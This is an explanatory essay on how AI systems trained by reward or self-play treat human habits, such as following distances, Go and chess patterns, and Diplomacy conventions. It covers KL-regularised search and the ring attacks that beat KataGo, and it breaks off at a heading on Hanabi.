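# Telling inherited human errors from human values when AI learns beyond human data

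## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI system can learn a task by copying people, or by trying things out and keeping whatever raises its score. Learning by score takes little or no human data, and it produces systems that do many things differently from people. Some of the human habits these systems lack are mistakes, some are conventions that work because everyone follows them, and some express what people want. Researchers have had to tell these apart in board games, self-driving cars, bail decisions and the rating of language models, usually without a settled method.

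"Human pattern" is a neutral term for any regularity in what people do. An error is a pattern that makes people do worse by their own aims. A convention is a pattern that works because others follow it, though a different one would have worked as well. A preference is something a person wants for its own sake or would still want after reflection. A value is a lasting, general preference.

### A long gap on the road

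A driver who leaves a long gap to the car ahead may be wrong about the brakes. The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026) reports a poll of 10,030 members of the British motoring organisation, who guessed the stopping distances printed in the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users. Their average guess for the braking distance at 20 mph was 25 metres, and the Code gives 6. At 30 mph they guessed 34 metres against 14. The overestimate shrinks as speed rises, and at 70 mph they guessed slightly low (72 metres against 75), so misjudging the brakes could explain a needlessly long gap in town but is unlikely to explain one on the motorway. The poll is weak evidence about the gaps drivers actually leave, because it asked members to recall a table, and the same release reports that a third of drivers ignore the "two-second" rule for following distance or have never heard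 of it.

The driver may instead be copying the surrounding traffic. Where cars keep two seconds apart, people plan their merges around gaps of that size, and a car that closes up to half a second upsets those plans. In *Do drivers reduce their headway to a lead vehicle* (Gouy, Diels and colleagues, 2013), 42 people followed a car in a simulator, in some runs beside a platoon, a string of electronically coupled vehicles. The study measured the gap each person felt safe with separately from the gap that person kept. The preferred gap did not change, but the actual gap varied with the traffic. A later simulator study, *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2014), found that 30 participants followed more closely beside platoons with gaps of 0.3 seconds than beside platoons with gaps of 1.4 seconds, and that the effect did not carry over to the next run.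 Both experiments show that nearby traffic influences how closely people follow, but not that the shared gap helps drivers coordinate, which it would have to do to be a convention in the full sense.

A dislike of closeness, or of risk, would produce the same gap. In *Biosignal Analysis to Assess Mental Stress in Automatic Driving of Trucks*, Zheng, Yamabe and colleagues (2015) sat ten men in a simulated truck that followed another at 80 km/h and braked by itself. The men only had to look ahead, but a stress index computed from the sweat on their palms rose from 0.85 at a gap of 12 metres to 1.21 at 8 metres and 2.26 at 4 metres. This looks like a preference for distance itself, but a man who doubted that the truck would brake in time would also sweat, and his doubt would be a false belief about the brakes.

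Last, the driver may have no time to calculate the exact gap, which depends on speed, reaction time, the brakes of both cars and the state of the road. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) treats people in general as approximating the best action within a limited budget of computation. A field study, *Minimum and comfortable driving headways* (2001), is consistent with this. Behind lead cars travelling at 50 to 100 km/h, drivers kept the same gap in seconds at every speed, and their smallest gaps bore no significant relation to how quickly they could brake. A constant gap in seconds is a decent shortcut, because if both cars brake equally hard, the distance needed is roughly speed multiplied by reaction time. An exact calculation would use the driver's own reaction time, which these drivers' gaps did not reflect. Still, it would be harsh to call the rule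 an error, since it may be the best policy available to someone with a second to decide.

### What a car with perfect brakes should do

Now suppose a car can brake perfectly. Its computer calculates the stopping distance to the centimetre and brakes without delay.

If the driver had misjudged the brakes, the car should close the gap, and the driver would have no reason to object once shown the figures. If the gap was a convention, the car should keep the distance that other people expect, however good its brakes are, for as long as people make up the traffic. On a road with only machines, some other distance would do. If a passenger dislikes closeness, the car should keep the long gap even though it adds nothing to safety, because the passenger wanted to feel at ease. If the gap came from a rule of thumb, the car should discard the rule and calculate what the rule approximated. This needs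 some care, because a crude rule may leave a margin for things that an exact calculation omits, such as a patch of ice or a load falling off a lorry.

A roadside camera would record the same gap in all four cases, but other observations can separate some of them. A driver who closes up after reading the Highway Code had probably misjudged the brakes, and one who closes up only when the neighbours do was probably copying them. How someone drives can be a very poor guide to how they prefer to be driven. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving in a simulator and later had them ride as passengers in simulated cars with several driving styles, including their own in disguise. Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, and distance to the car ahead was one of the measures of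 defensiveness. On each task, at least 80% chose the style they believed was closest to theirs, but roughly half or more were wrong about which style that was. A car that copied these drivers' gaps would therefore have given many of them a ride they did not want, though the size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 15 students and did not test them on a real road.

### Reward, policy and planner

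Three technical terms make the differences between the drivers easier to state. A reward function is the rule that gives a number to each outcome or action, for example +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation; "at 30 mph, stay 25 metres back" would be a fragment of one. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe it as a bridge between the two, and they place all of a person's rationality and all of their biases in it. (A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of rational choice. Whether a given bias is also an error can be disputed.)

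The driver who dislikes closeness has an unusual reward function. The driver who misjudges the brakes and the driver who counts seconds have imperfect planners. The driver who follows convention may have an ordinary reward function and a flawless planner, in which case everyone else's policies explain the gap.

Machines can acquire a policy in several ways. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its trainers have set. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the agent acts against or alongside copies of itself, so its opponents and partners improve as it does. In imitation learning, the learner receives records of what an expert did in each situation and fits a policy that reproduces those actions, without using a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning also begins with records of behaviour but tries to recover the reward function behind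 them. This would be useful in the gap example, because a car that had correctly inferred "no collisions, and arrive in good time" could pursue those aims with its own brakes and without the driver's mistaken figures.

### Boltzmann-rational choice

To infer a reward function from behaviour, a researcher must assume something about how reliably people choose what is better for them. The usual assumption is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to everything from demonstrations to switching a robot off. For two options A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability of choosing A is

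P(A) = exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B)))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. If A's reward is higher by d, the person picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β·d)), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For a reward difference of 1, the person picks the better option 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. As β grows, this share approaches 100%. The probability depends only on the product of β and d, so a frequency of 73% fits a difference of 1 at β = 1 as well as a difference of one third at β = 3.

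The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer what people value from their choices. For example, with β = 1, one hypothesis might be that a long gap is worth 1 more to the driver than a short one, and another that it is worth 1 less. Each long gap is then about 2.7 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second (73% against 27%). Ten long gaps in a row are about 22,000 times as probable.

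This works well for random slips, which cancel out over many choices. But a driver who misjudges the brakes makes the same mistake every morning, and each repetition counts as further evidence that the driver likes keeping a distance. More data then increases confidence in the wrong conclusion. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied this kind of case in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. Behaviour that looks poor can be close to optimal given the person's beliefs about how the world responds. If the inference assumes those beliefs are correct, it produces the wrong reward function. The researchers therefore estimated the beliefs first, from tasks whose goals they already knew. In a study with 12 players of a moon-landing game, the estimated beliefs explained the players' moves better than the game's real physics did.

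Other researchers model particular biases one at a time, as *Human irrationality* (2021) does for short-sightedness, unwarranted optimism, loss aversion and others. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain people's behavior when the researcher knows their reward, it cannot recover the reward from their behavior. The model remains in use despite these criticisms, partly because a single parameter, β, covers the whole range from random to optimal choice, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes before arguing for alternatives. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model for learning from human ratings, generally with one fixed β for all the noise in them.

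### How much human data a system starts from

At one extreme, a system starts with only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that began with random play and within 24 hours reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It had to be trained separately for each game; a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. Later versions did not need to be given the rules either, according to an interview in Communications of the ACM with David Silver, who led the research. People still supplied the definition of winning.

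The next step up is a small sample of human behaviour. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play, rewarding them only for arriving safely. They then repeated the training with an added penalty for straying from a model trained on 30 minutes of human driving. The cars trained without human data threaded through narrow gaps, while those trained with it kept greater following distances and yielded at intersections.

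By contrast, developers first train language models to predict an enormous body of human writing. They then have the models attempt problems, often ones with checkable answers, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. The models already have human patterns of every kind when this trial and error begins, and the reward strengthens some and weakens others. Harris (2025) reports in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* that Silver wants AI to leave this "era of human data" for an "era of experience". Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that investors have valued Silver's company at $5 billion.

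### Why learning from reward makes the question sharper

Designers of an imitator can put the question off, because the imitator copies the long gap whether the cause was a false belief about brakes or a dislike of closeness. The result may be mediocre, but nothing people cared about is lost. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains that imitators are not built to do better than their experts. According to Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, standard methods absorb the weaknesses of poor demonstrators along with the skill of good ones.

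An imitator can, however, outperform its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) sets out conditions for this, one of which is that the sources' errors are uncorrelated. If one driver brakes too early and another too late, a model that favours the most common action can do better than either. Shared errors remain, and an average guess of 25 metres for a braking distance of 6 metres suggests one. In the data, a shared error looks very much like a shared preference.

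A system that learns from reward has the opposite weakness. It keeps a pattern only if the pattern raises the score or nothing in training discourages it. With +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision, a car with perfect brakes gains nothing by leaving a gap behind the car ahead, and training will tend to remove the gap. This corrects the driver's mistake about braking, but it also removes the passenger's ease and the spacing that other drivers counted on. *SPACeR* (2025), on self-play for driving, warns that policies which maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

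A designer can write the gap into the reward function or penalise departures from human driving. Either way, the designer must first decide that the gap is worth protecting, which depends on why people leave it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's aims from their mistakes, so watching drivers for longer is not enough to find out. The designer also has to add a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as rational or valuable that cannot be inferred from behaviour.

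## Go and chess: when the rules settle what counts as a mistake

People who play Go or chess seriously want to win, and the rules determine who has won. A habit that loses games is therefore a mistake by the players' own standards. This makes these games the easiest place to see what a self-taught system does with human patterns.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its designers first trained it to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by having it play against itself. They trained a later version, AlphaGo Zero, without the human games. DeepMind (2017) explained that human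 knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable" for some problems.

### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program that combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). Its parameters start at random, so its first move probabilities are useless.

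The search improves on the proposals by looking ahead. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position, choosing at every step the move a with the highest Q(a) + U(a). Q(a) is the average estimate of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U(a) is a bonus for moves that look promising to the network but that the search has rarely tried:

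U(a) = c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Suppose N is 100. A move with a probability of 40% that has been tried 99 times gets a bonus of 0.04c, while an untried move with a probability of 5% gets 0.5c. The search will soon try the second move unless the first has a much better average. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for every move on the path.

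After 1,600 simulations the best moves have usually collected the most tries. The program turns these counts into a new set of probabilities, π, and picks its move from them. They tend to be much stronger than the network's own proposals. Both sides play this way to the end of the game, when the winner receives z = +1 and the loser z = −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

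plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term is small if the network predicted the actual winner, and the second if its proposals resembled the search's choices. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from.

People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, a scoring method, the grid and the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original. They left out even the rule of thumb, standard in earlier programs, that a player must not fill in the empty points that keep its own stones alive. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

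AlphaZero applies the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. Chess games can end in a draw, so the outcome z can also be 0, and the network estimates the expected result. The designers also dropped the assumption about rotated boards, because pawns move in only one direction. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the champion chess program at the time.

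### Which human patterns survived

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on a collection of amateur human games. They then tested both networks on professional games. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the professionals' moves and the self-taught one 49.0%. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting to learn. (The text of the paper credits the human-trained network with better predictions of who won the professional games, but the paper's table of errors favours the self-taught one, 0.177 against 0.207.)

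AlphaGo Master was a harder test than amateur games. It used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against Master. Master also used hand-designed features, so starting from human games may not account for the whole difference.

AlphaGo Zero discovered many human patterns on its own and later abandoned some of them. During training it found five joseki, standard sequences of corner moves, that professionals commonly play. Ten hours in, it favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours its most frequent sequence was the "3-3 invasion", also common among professionals, but it later favoured a variation that was new to human players. It was slow to learn the ladder, a chase that can run across the whole board, which human beginners learn in their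 first lessons.

AlphaZero and human players agree more in chess. AlphaZero rediscovered the 12 most popular human openings and played each frequently during training. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) estimated how much each piece contributed to the network's evaluations. These values converged towards those in chess manuals, although no one had given them to the network. A human pattern is unlikely to be an error if a system that has never seen a human game also arrives at it.

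The reverse inference is less safe, because a program may drop a habit that was good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting points and looked at the Ruy Lopez, an old and respected chess opening. Black has two main replies, a pawn move and a knight move, and many experts today consider them equally good. Two runs ended with probabilities of 89% and 86% for the pawn move and less than 8% for the knight move. Two others ended with 93% and 89% for the knight move and less than 5% for the pawn move. Someone who had seen only one run could easily have concluded that the neglected reply was a human error. The replies aren't conventions either, since each would work just as well if nobody else played it.

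### What makes a move an error

In a two-player game without chance or hidden information, every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly. A move is an error if it makes that result worse for the player who made it. Nobody can calculate these results for a full game of Go or chess, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, mainly that programs without a particular habit beat opponents who have it. This evidence is useful because the players have accepted winning as the aim and neither has to cooperate with the other. In games with partners, such as Diplomacy and Hanabi, some habits work only because others share them.

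However, the definition assumes a perfect opponent, and human opponents make mistakes. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, point out that a human player in a drawn position may complicate the game in the hope that the opponent will go wrong. A player who is ahead may simplify to save time and energy and reduce the chance of a blunder. Such moves can be slightly worse against perfect play and still improve the player's odds in the actual game. AlphaZero trained only against an opponent as strong as itself, and its reward function did not favour short games, so nothing in training encouraged either habit. Calling these habits errors would apply a standard that suits AlphaZero better than a tired person playing another person.

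### What the score leaves out

AlphaGo Zero receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Suppose one move has a 99% chance of leading to a half-point win, and another has a 98% chance of leading to a twenty-point win. The expected rewards are 0.98 and 0.96, so the program should play the first.

A person might well choose the second. The choice is sensible if the player expects to make mistakes later and wants a cushion of twenty points, an error if the player overrates the danger to a small lead, and a preference if the player enjoys winning by a lot. The reward function penalises it by the same amount in every case. A designer who wants larger margins has to include them in the objective, as some designers of Go programs have done.

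The score also cannot show whether a game is worth playing. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a study made with Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, explored alternative rules for chess. One variant abolishes castling, the move that brings the king to safety beside a rook. AlphaZero learned the variants by self-play, and the results of its games measured how balanced each was between White and Black. Kramnik judged which variants produced games worth playing, which self-play could not do. A variant in which every game ended in a draw would be perfectly balanced, but most people would find it dull. So although the rules settle what counts as a mistake within a game, choosing the rules depends on what people enjoy.

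### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero examines about 80,000 chess positions a second, so a human habit that it lacks could still be the best a person can manage. One way to find out is to teach people the alternative. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four grandmasters, identified in their 2023 version as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

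The researchers first had to extract something to teach. They looked for "concepts" in the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a position to a move. For a given position they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it rated lower. They then looked for a direction v in the space of activations along which the preferred line always scored at least as high:

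v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and the inferior line. (For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.) Among the directions that met these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, to keep irrelevant information out.

To test whether a candidate concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version played better in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1% of the remainder, keeping only concepts that could be reconstructed more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

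Each grandmaster then received puzzles on three or four concepts. In the first phase, they proposed moves without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, but no names or explanations for the concepts. In the third, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
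| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour weakens the shelter of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White comes out ahead by giving up the queen four moves after the bishop goes to g5, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained why it worked. The grandmaster's aim had not changed, and there was no reason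 to defend the old choice.

The scores are weaker evidence. A "correct" answer was whatever AlphaZero would have played, so the scores measure agreement with the program, not games won. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. Schut and colleagues concede that the players may only have learned to look for strange moves, though they think this is less likely in people who look for such moves professionally. They call the result a proof of concept. In their notes for the third phase, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

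In Go, the evidence comes from ordinary play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues as finding that human players have improved since AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies. Every win is another player's loss, so win rates can't show whether players as a group have improved. That requires an outside standard, and strong Go programs are the obvious choice. For example, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, based on how much an added move changes its forecast of who will own each point. The results stayed stable when KataGo searched ten times as much, so random noise is unlikely to be a problem, but this check would not reveal a mistake that KataGo makes at every depth of search.

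### Groups that amateurs read correctly

KataGo does make such mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe and loses all of it. The attack can succeed even when KataGo runs 10 million steps of search per move. A Go expert on the research team learned to carry it out without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

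The weakness is easy for people to understand. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an experienced player can easily explain the defence to a novice. They tested whether retraining or redesigning the program would remove the weakness.

KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against it, and one of them, which used a larger ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network. KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move in those games, and it is already superhuman at 64. Another adversary found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and cannot legally recapture.

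The researchers next spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary to beat the program and the program to resist the adversary. The program learned to beat each adversary it trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, still won 81% of games at 512 steps of search. The new attacks used rings with different shapes inside them. To a human player the differences are slight and the defence is about equally easy, but the program had not learned a defence general enough to cover them all.

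Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program also lost to ring attacks. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other strong programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt. Having ruled out the network type, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely explore such positions, and if both sides misjudge a ring in the same way, neither exploits the other's mistake.

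A self-taught system may therefore lack a human habit for either of two reasons. It may have tried the habit in self-play and dropped it as inferior, as apparently happened with some of the corner sequences, or it may hardly ever have met the situations in which the habit matters. KataGo's average strength does not show which reason applies, because games against ordinary opponents rarely reach the positions where it fails. Finding those positions took an opponent built to look for them. Because the rules of Go determine who wins, KataGo's losses in those games were enough to show that the amateurs' way of reading a ring was right and not just a preference.

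## Diplomacy and Hanabi: habits that work only because others share them

In Go and chess, a habit that loses games is a mistake. In games where players depend on each other, a habit can succeed with one partner and fail with another. A program that lacks a habit people share may do well with copies of itself and badly with people, although neither side has made a mistake.

Philosophers usually analyse such habits using David Lewis's account in *Convention* (1969), which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem, a situation in which people want their actions to fit together and could achieve this in more than one way. Each person prefers to follow the regularity as long as the others do, and would prefer a different one if the others followed that instead. For example, some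 groups greet each other with a bow and others with a handshake, and either works once the group has settled on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that eating and sleeping are not conventions, even though everyone does them.

### What self-play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a strategy that secures a certain average result against any opponent, and in a balanced game a player who uses it will not lose on average. Sound self-play algorithms converge on such a strategy if they have enough computing power and memory. Two separate training runs may produce different styles of play, but the guarantee covers each program against the other and against people. (KataGo's losses to ring attacks show how far a real program can remain from this ideal.)

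The guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate. Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and each must keep to their own left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they bump into each other.

| | Other person keeps left | Other person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep left** | 1 | 0 |
| **You keep right** | 0 | 1 |

Two copies of a program that learn this game by trial and error begin by choosing at random. If "left" happens to succeed slightly more often at first, training reinforces it in both copies until they always keep left and always score 1. Another run may just as easily settle on "right". A program from the first run would score 0 when paired with one from the second, or in a building where people keep right. The problem would not show up in its training scores, because they are already perfect.

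Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that more computing power would not help. In their example, players of a cooperative game can talk to each other, and a program that learned the game from scratch by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### DORA in two-player and seven-player Diplomacy

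In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move units around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins outright. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts, so seven equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages, so allies have to guess each other's orders from the moves so far and what players usually do.

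Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without any human games. They first tried a zero-sum, two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA averaged a score of 78% over 26 games against top human players, after an adjustment for luck, although the players had been free to practise against it.

They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested it with SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games. In each test, one copy of a program played among six copies of another.

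| Single copy | Six copies | Average score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Version started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

Neither DORA nor SearchBot was simply the stronger player, because each did badly among six copies of the other. A stronger player would have scored more than 14.3%, an even share among seven players. Two runs of DORA that differed only in their random seed also each fell well below an even share among copies of the other. Since both runs used the same method, it would make little sense to say that each had uncovered the other's mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs settled on different equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone.

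The version in the last row learned in a similar way but began with networks trained on human games. During training it also kept drawing its candidate moves from the original human-trained network. These two differences were enough to raise performance among human-like players from below average to very strong. The scores show that DORA's play fitted badly with that of programs trained on human games, but not which habits it lacked.

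### A penalty for straying from human play

A program that starts from human play can still drift away from it. In their later work on Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues found that a version of DORA that started this way became worse at predicting human moves as self-play went on. A designer therefore needs a way to keep the program close to human play as it trains.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL for this purpose. They first train an anchor policy τ to imitate people. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

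Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, Q(a) is the average payoff of that action given what the other players do, and τ(a) is the probability that the anchor policy gives it. The first sum is the agent's expected payoff. The second is the KL divergence of π from τ, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets how much this divergence counts against the agent, and a penalty of this kind is called a KL penalty.

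The best policy follows from a short argument. At the maximum, the agent cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. This means that the quantity

Q(a) − λ·log(π(a)/τ(a))

must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the anchor policy treats all actions alike, this is Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, it is the same formula with each action weighted by how often people choose it.

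In a game, Q(a) depends on the other players, who are also adjusting their policies, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round it samples an action for every player, updates the average payoffs, and recomputes the policies from them. An extra smoothing term makes the early rounds more cautious, then shrinks towards zero, which leaves the formula above.

Suppose people choose a habitual action 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time. If the habit's reward is lower than the alternative's by c, the agent's odds of following the habit are 9·exp(−c/λ). The table shows how often the agent would follow it.

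| Cost of the habit (c) | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | under 1% | 77% | 89% |
| 0.22 | under 1% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.3 | under 1% | 31% | 87% |

With λ = 0.1, a habit that starts at 90% probability stays there if it loses no reward. Its probability falls to 50% if it loses 0.22 and to 31% if it loses 0.3. In general, a 90% habit falls to 50% when the lost reward equals λ·log(9), or about 2.2 times λ.

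### Which habits survive the penalty

This rule tends to preserve conventions. The calculation keeps the other players close to human play as well, so an agent that breaks a convention fails to coordinate with them and scores lower. The agent would therefore keep the convention even with a small λ. The rule removes most mistakes that lower the score a lot, but leaves those that lower it only slightly. A habit that has no effect on the score stays exactly as common as it is among people, whatever the reason for it.

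piKL preserves a human preference only if the score includes it or following it lowers the score only slightly. Some players might refuse to attack a long-standing ally, even when this would win them the game, because they would not enjoy winning that way. If 90% of players are loyal in a certain position, loyalty lowers the expected score by 0.3, and the score counts only supply centres, then an agent with λ = 0.1 stays loyal 31% of the time. It would do the same if the players had merely overlooked the attack. Its designer could protect loyalty by raising λ, but this would equally protect every oversight that was as common and lowered the score as much. The normative assumption in piKL is therefore that a habit is a mistake if it lowers the score a lot relative to λ. That is reasonable in a board game whose players have agreed to play for supply centres, but much less safe where the score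 is a designer's rough summary of what people want.

The penalty also hinders discovery. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.1, an action that people choose once in a million times can never become as likely as a habit they follow 90% of the time, because it would need a payoff advantage of 1.37 and the largest possible advantage is 1.

In the games that Jacob and colleagues tested, programs that stayed near human play lost surprisingly little strength. With λ = 0.1, their Diplomacy program predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted people about 6% better. They also put a chess network trained on human games into a search like AlphaZero's. This combination predicted 54.3% of the moves of players rated around 1900, compared with 53.2% for the network alone,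 and many of the search settings they tried improved both prediction and strength. The people the network copied had looked ahead before moving, but the network alone did not, and this evidently caused some of its blunders.

### Diplodocus against human players

The program Diplodocus combines piKL with self-play. It replaces the single λ with a range of values, in a variant called DiL-piKL, because some people follow typical play more closely than others. When Diplodocus works out what everyone is likely to do, it repeatedly draws each player's λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It then chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. (It uses higher values on the first turn, so that its openings are more varied and more like those of people.)

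At λ = 0.0001, a habit that humans follow 90% of the time drops to 50% in Diplodocus's play if it lowers the expected score by 0.00022. The penalty for departing from human play therefore preserves almost no habit that lowers the score. Human conventions must survive mainly because Diplodocus predicts that other players will follow them, so departing from them would lower its expected score.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which opponent was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs played 50 games each. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus came first and third by Elo, a rating that accounts for opponents' strength. Their average scores were 27% and 26%. Self-play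 had produced a superhuman player of two-player Diplomacy, but DORA, which was also trained by self-play, averaged 13% in this tournament, close to an even share among seven players, and came 32nd.

Diplodocus's scores have margins of error of about four percentage points, so the tournament does not prove that it is better than the best human players. The tournament also does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, a program trained to exploit an imitation of human play, which averaged 23% and came sixth. The difference was larger in games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. Three expert players also reviewed tournament games without knowing which program was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

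### Hanabi: coordinating without human data

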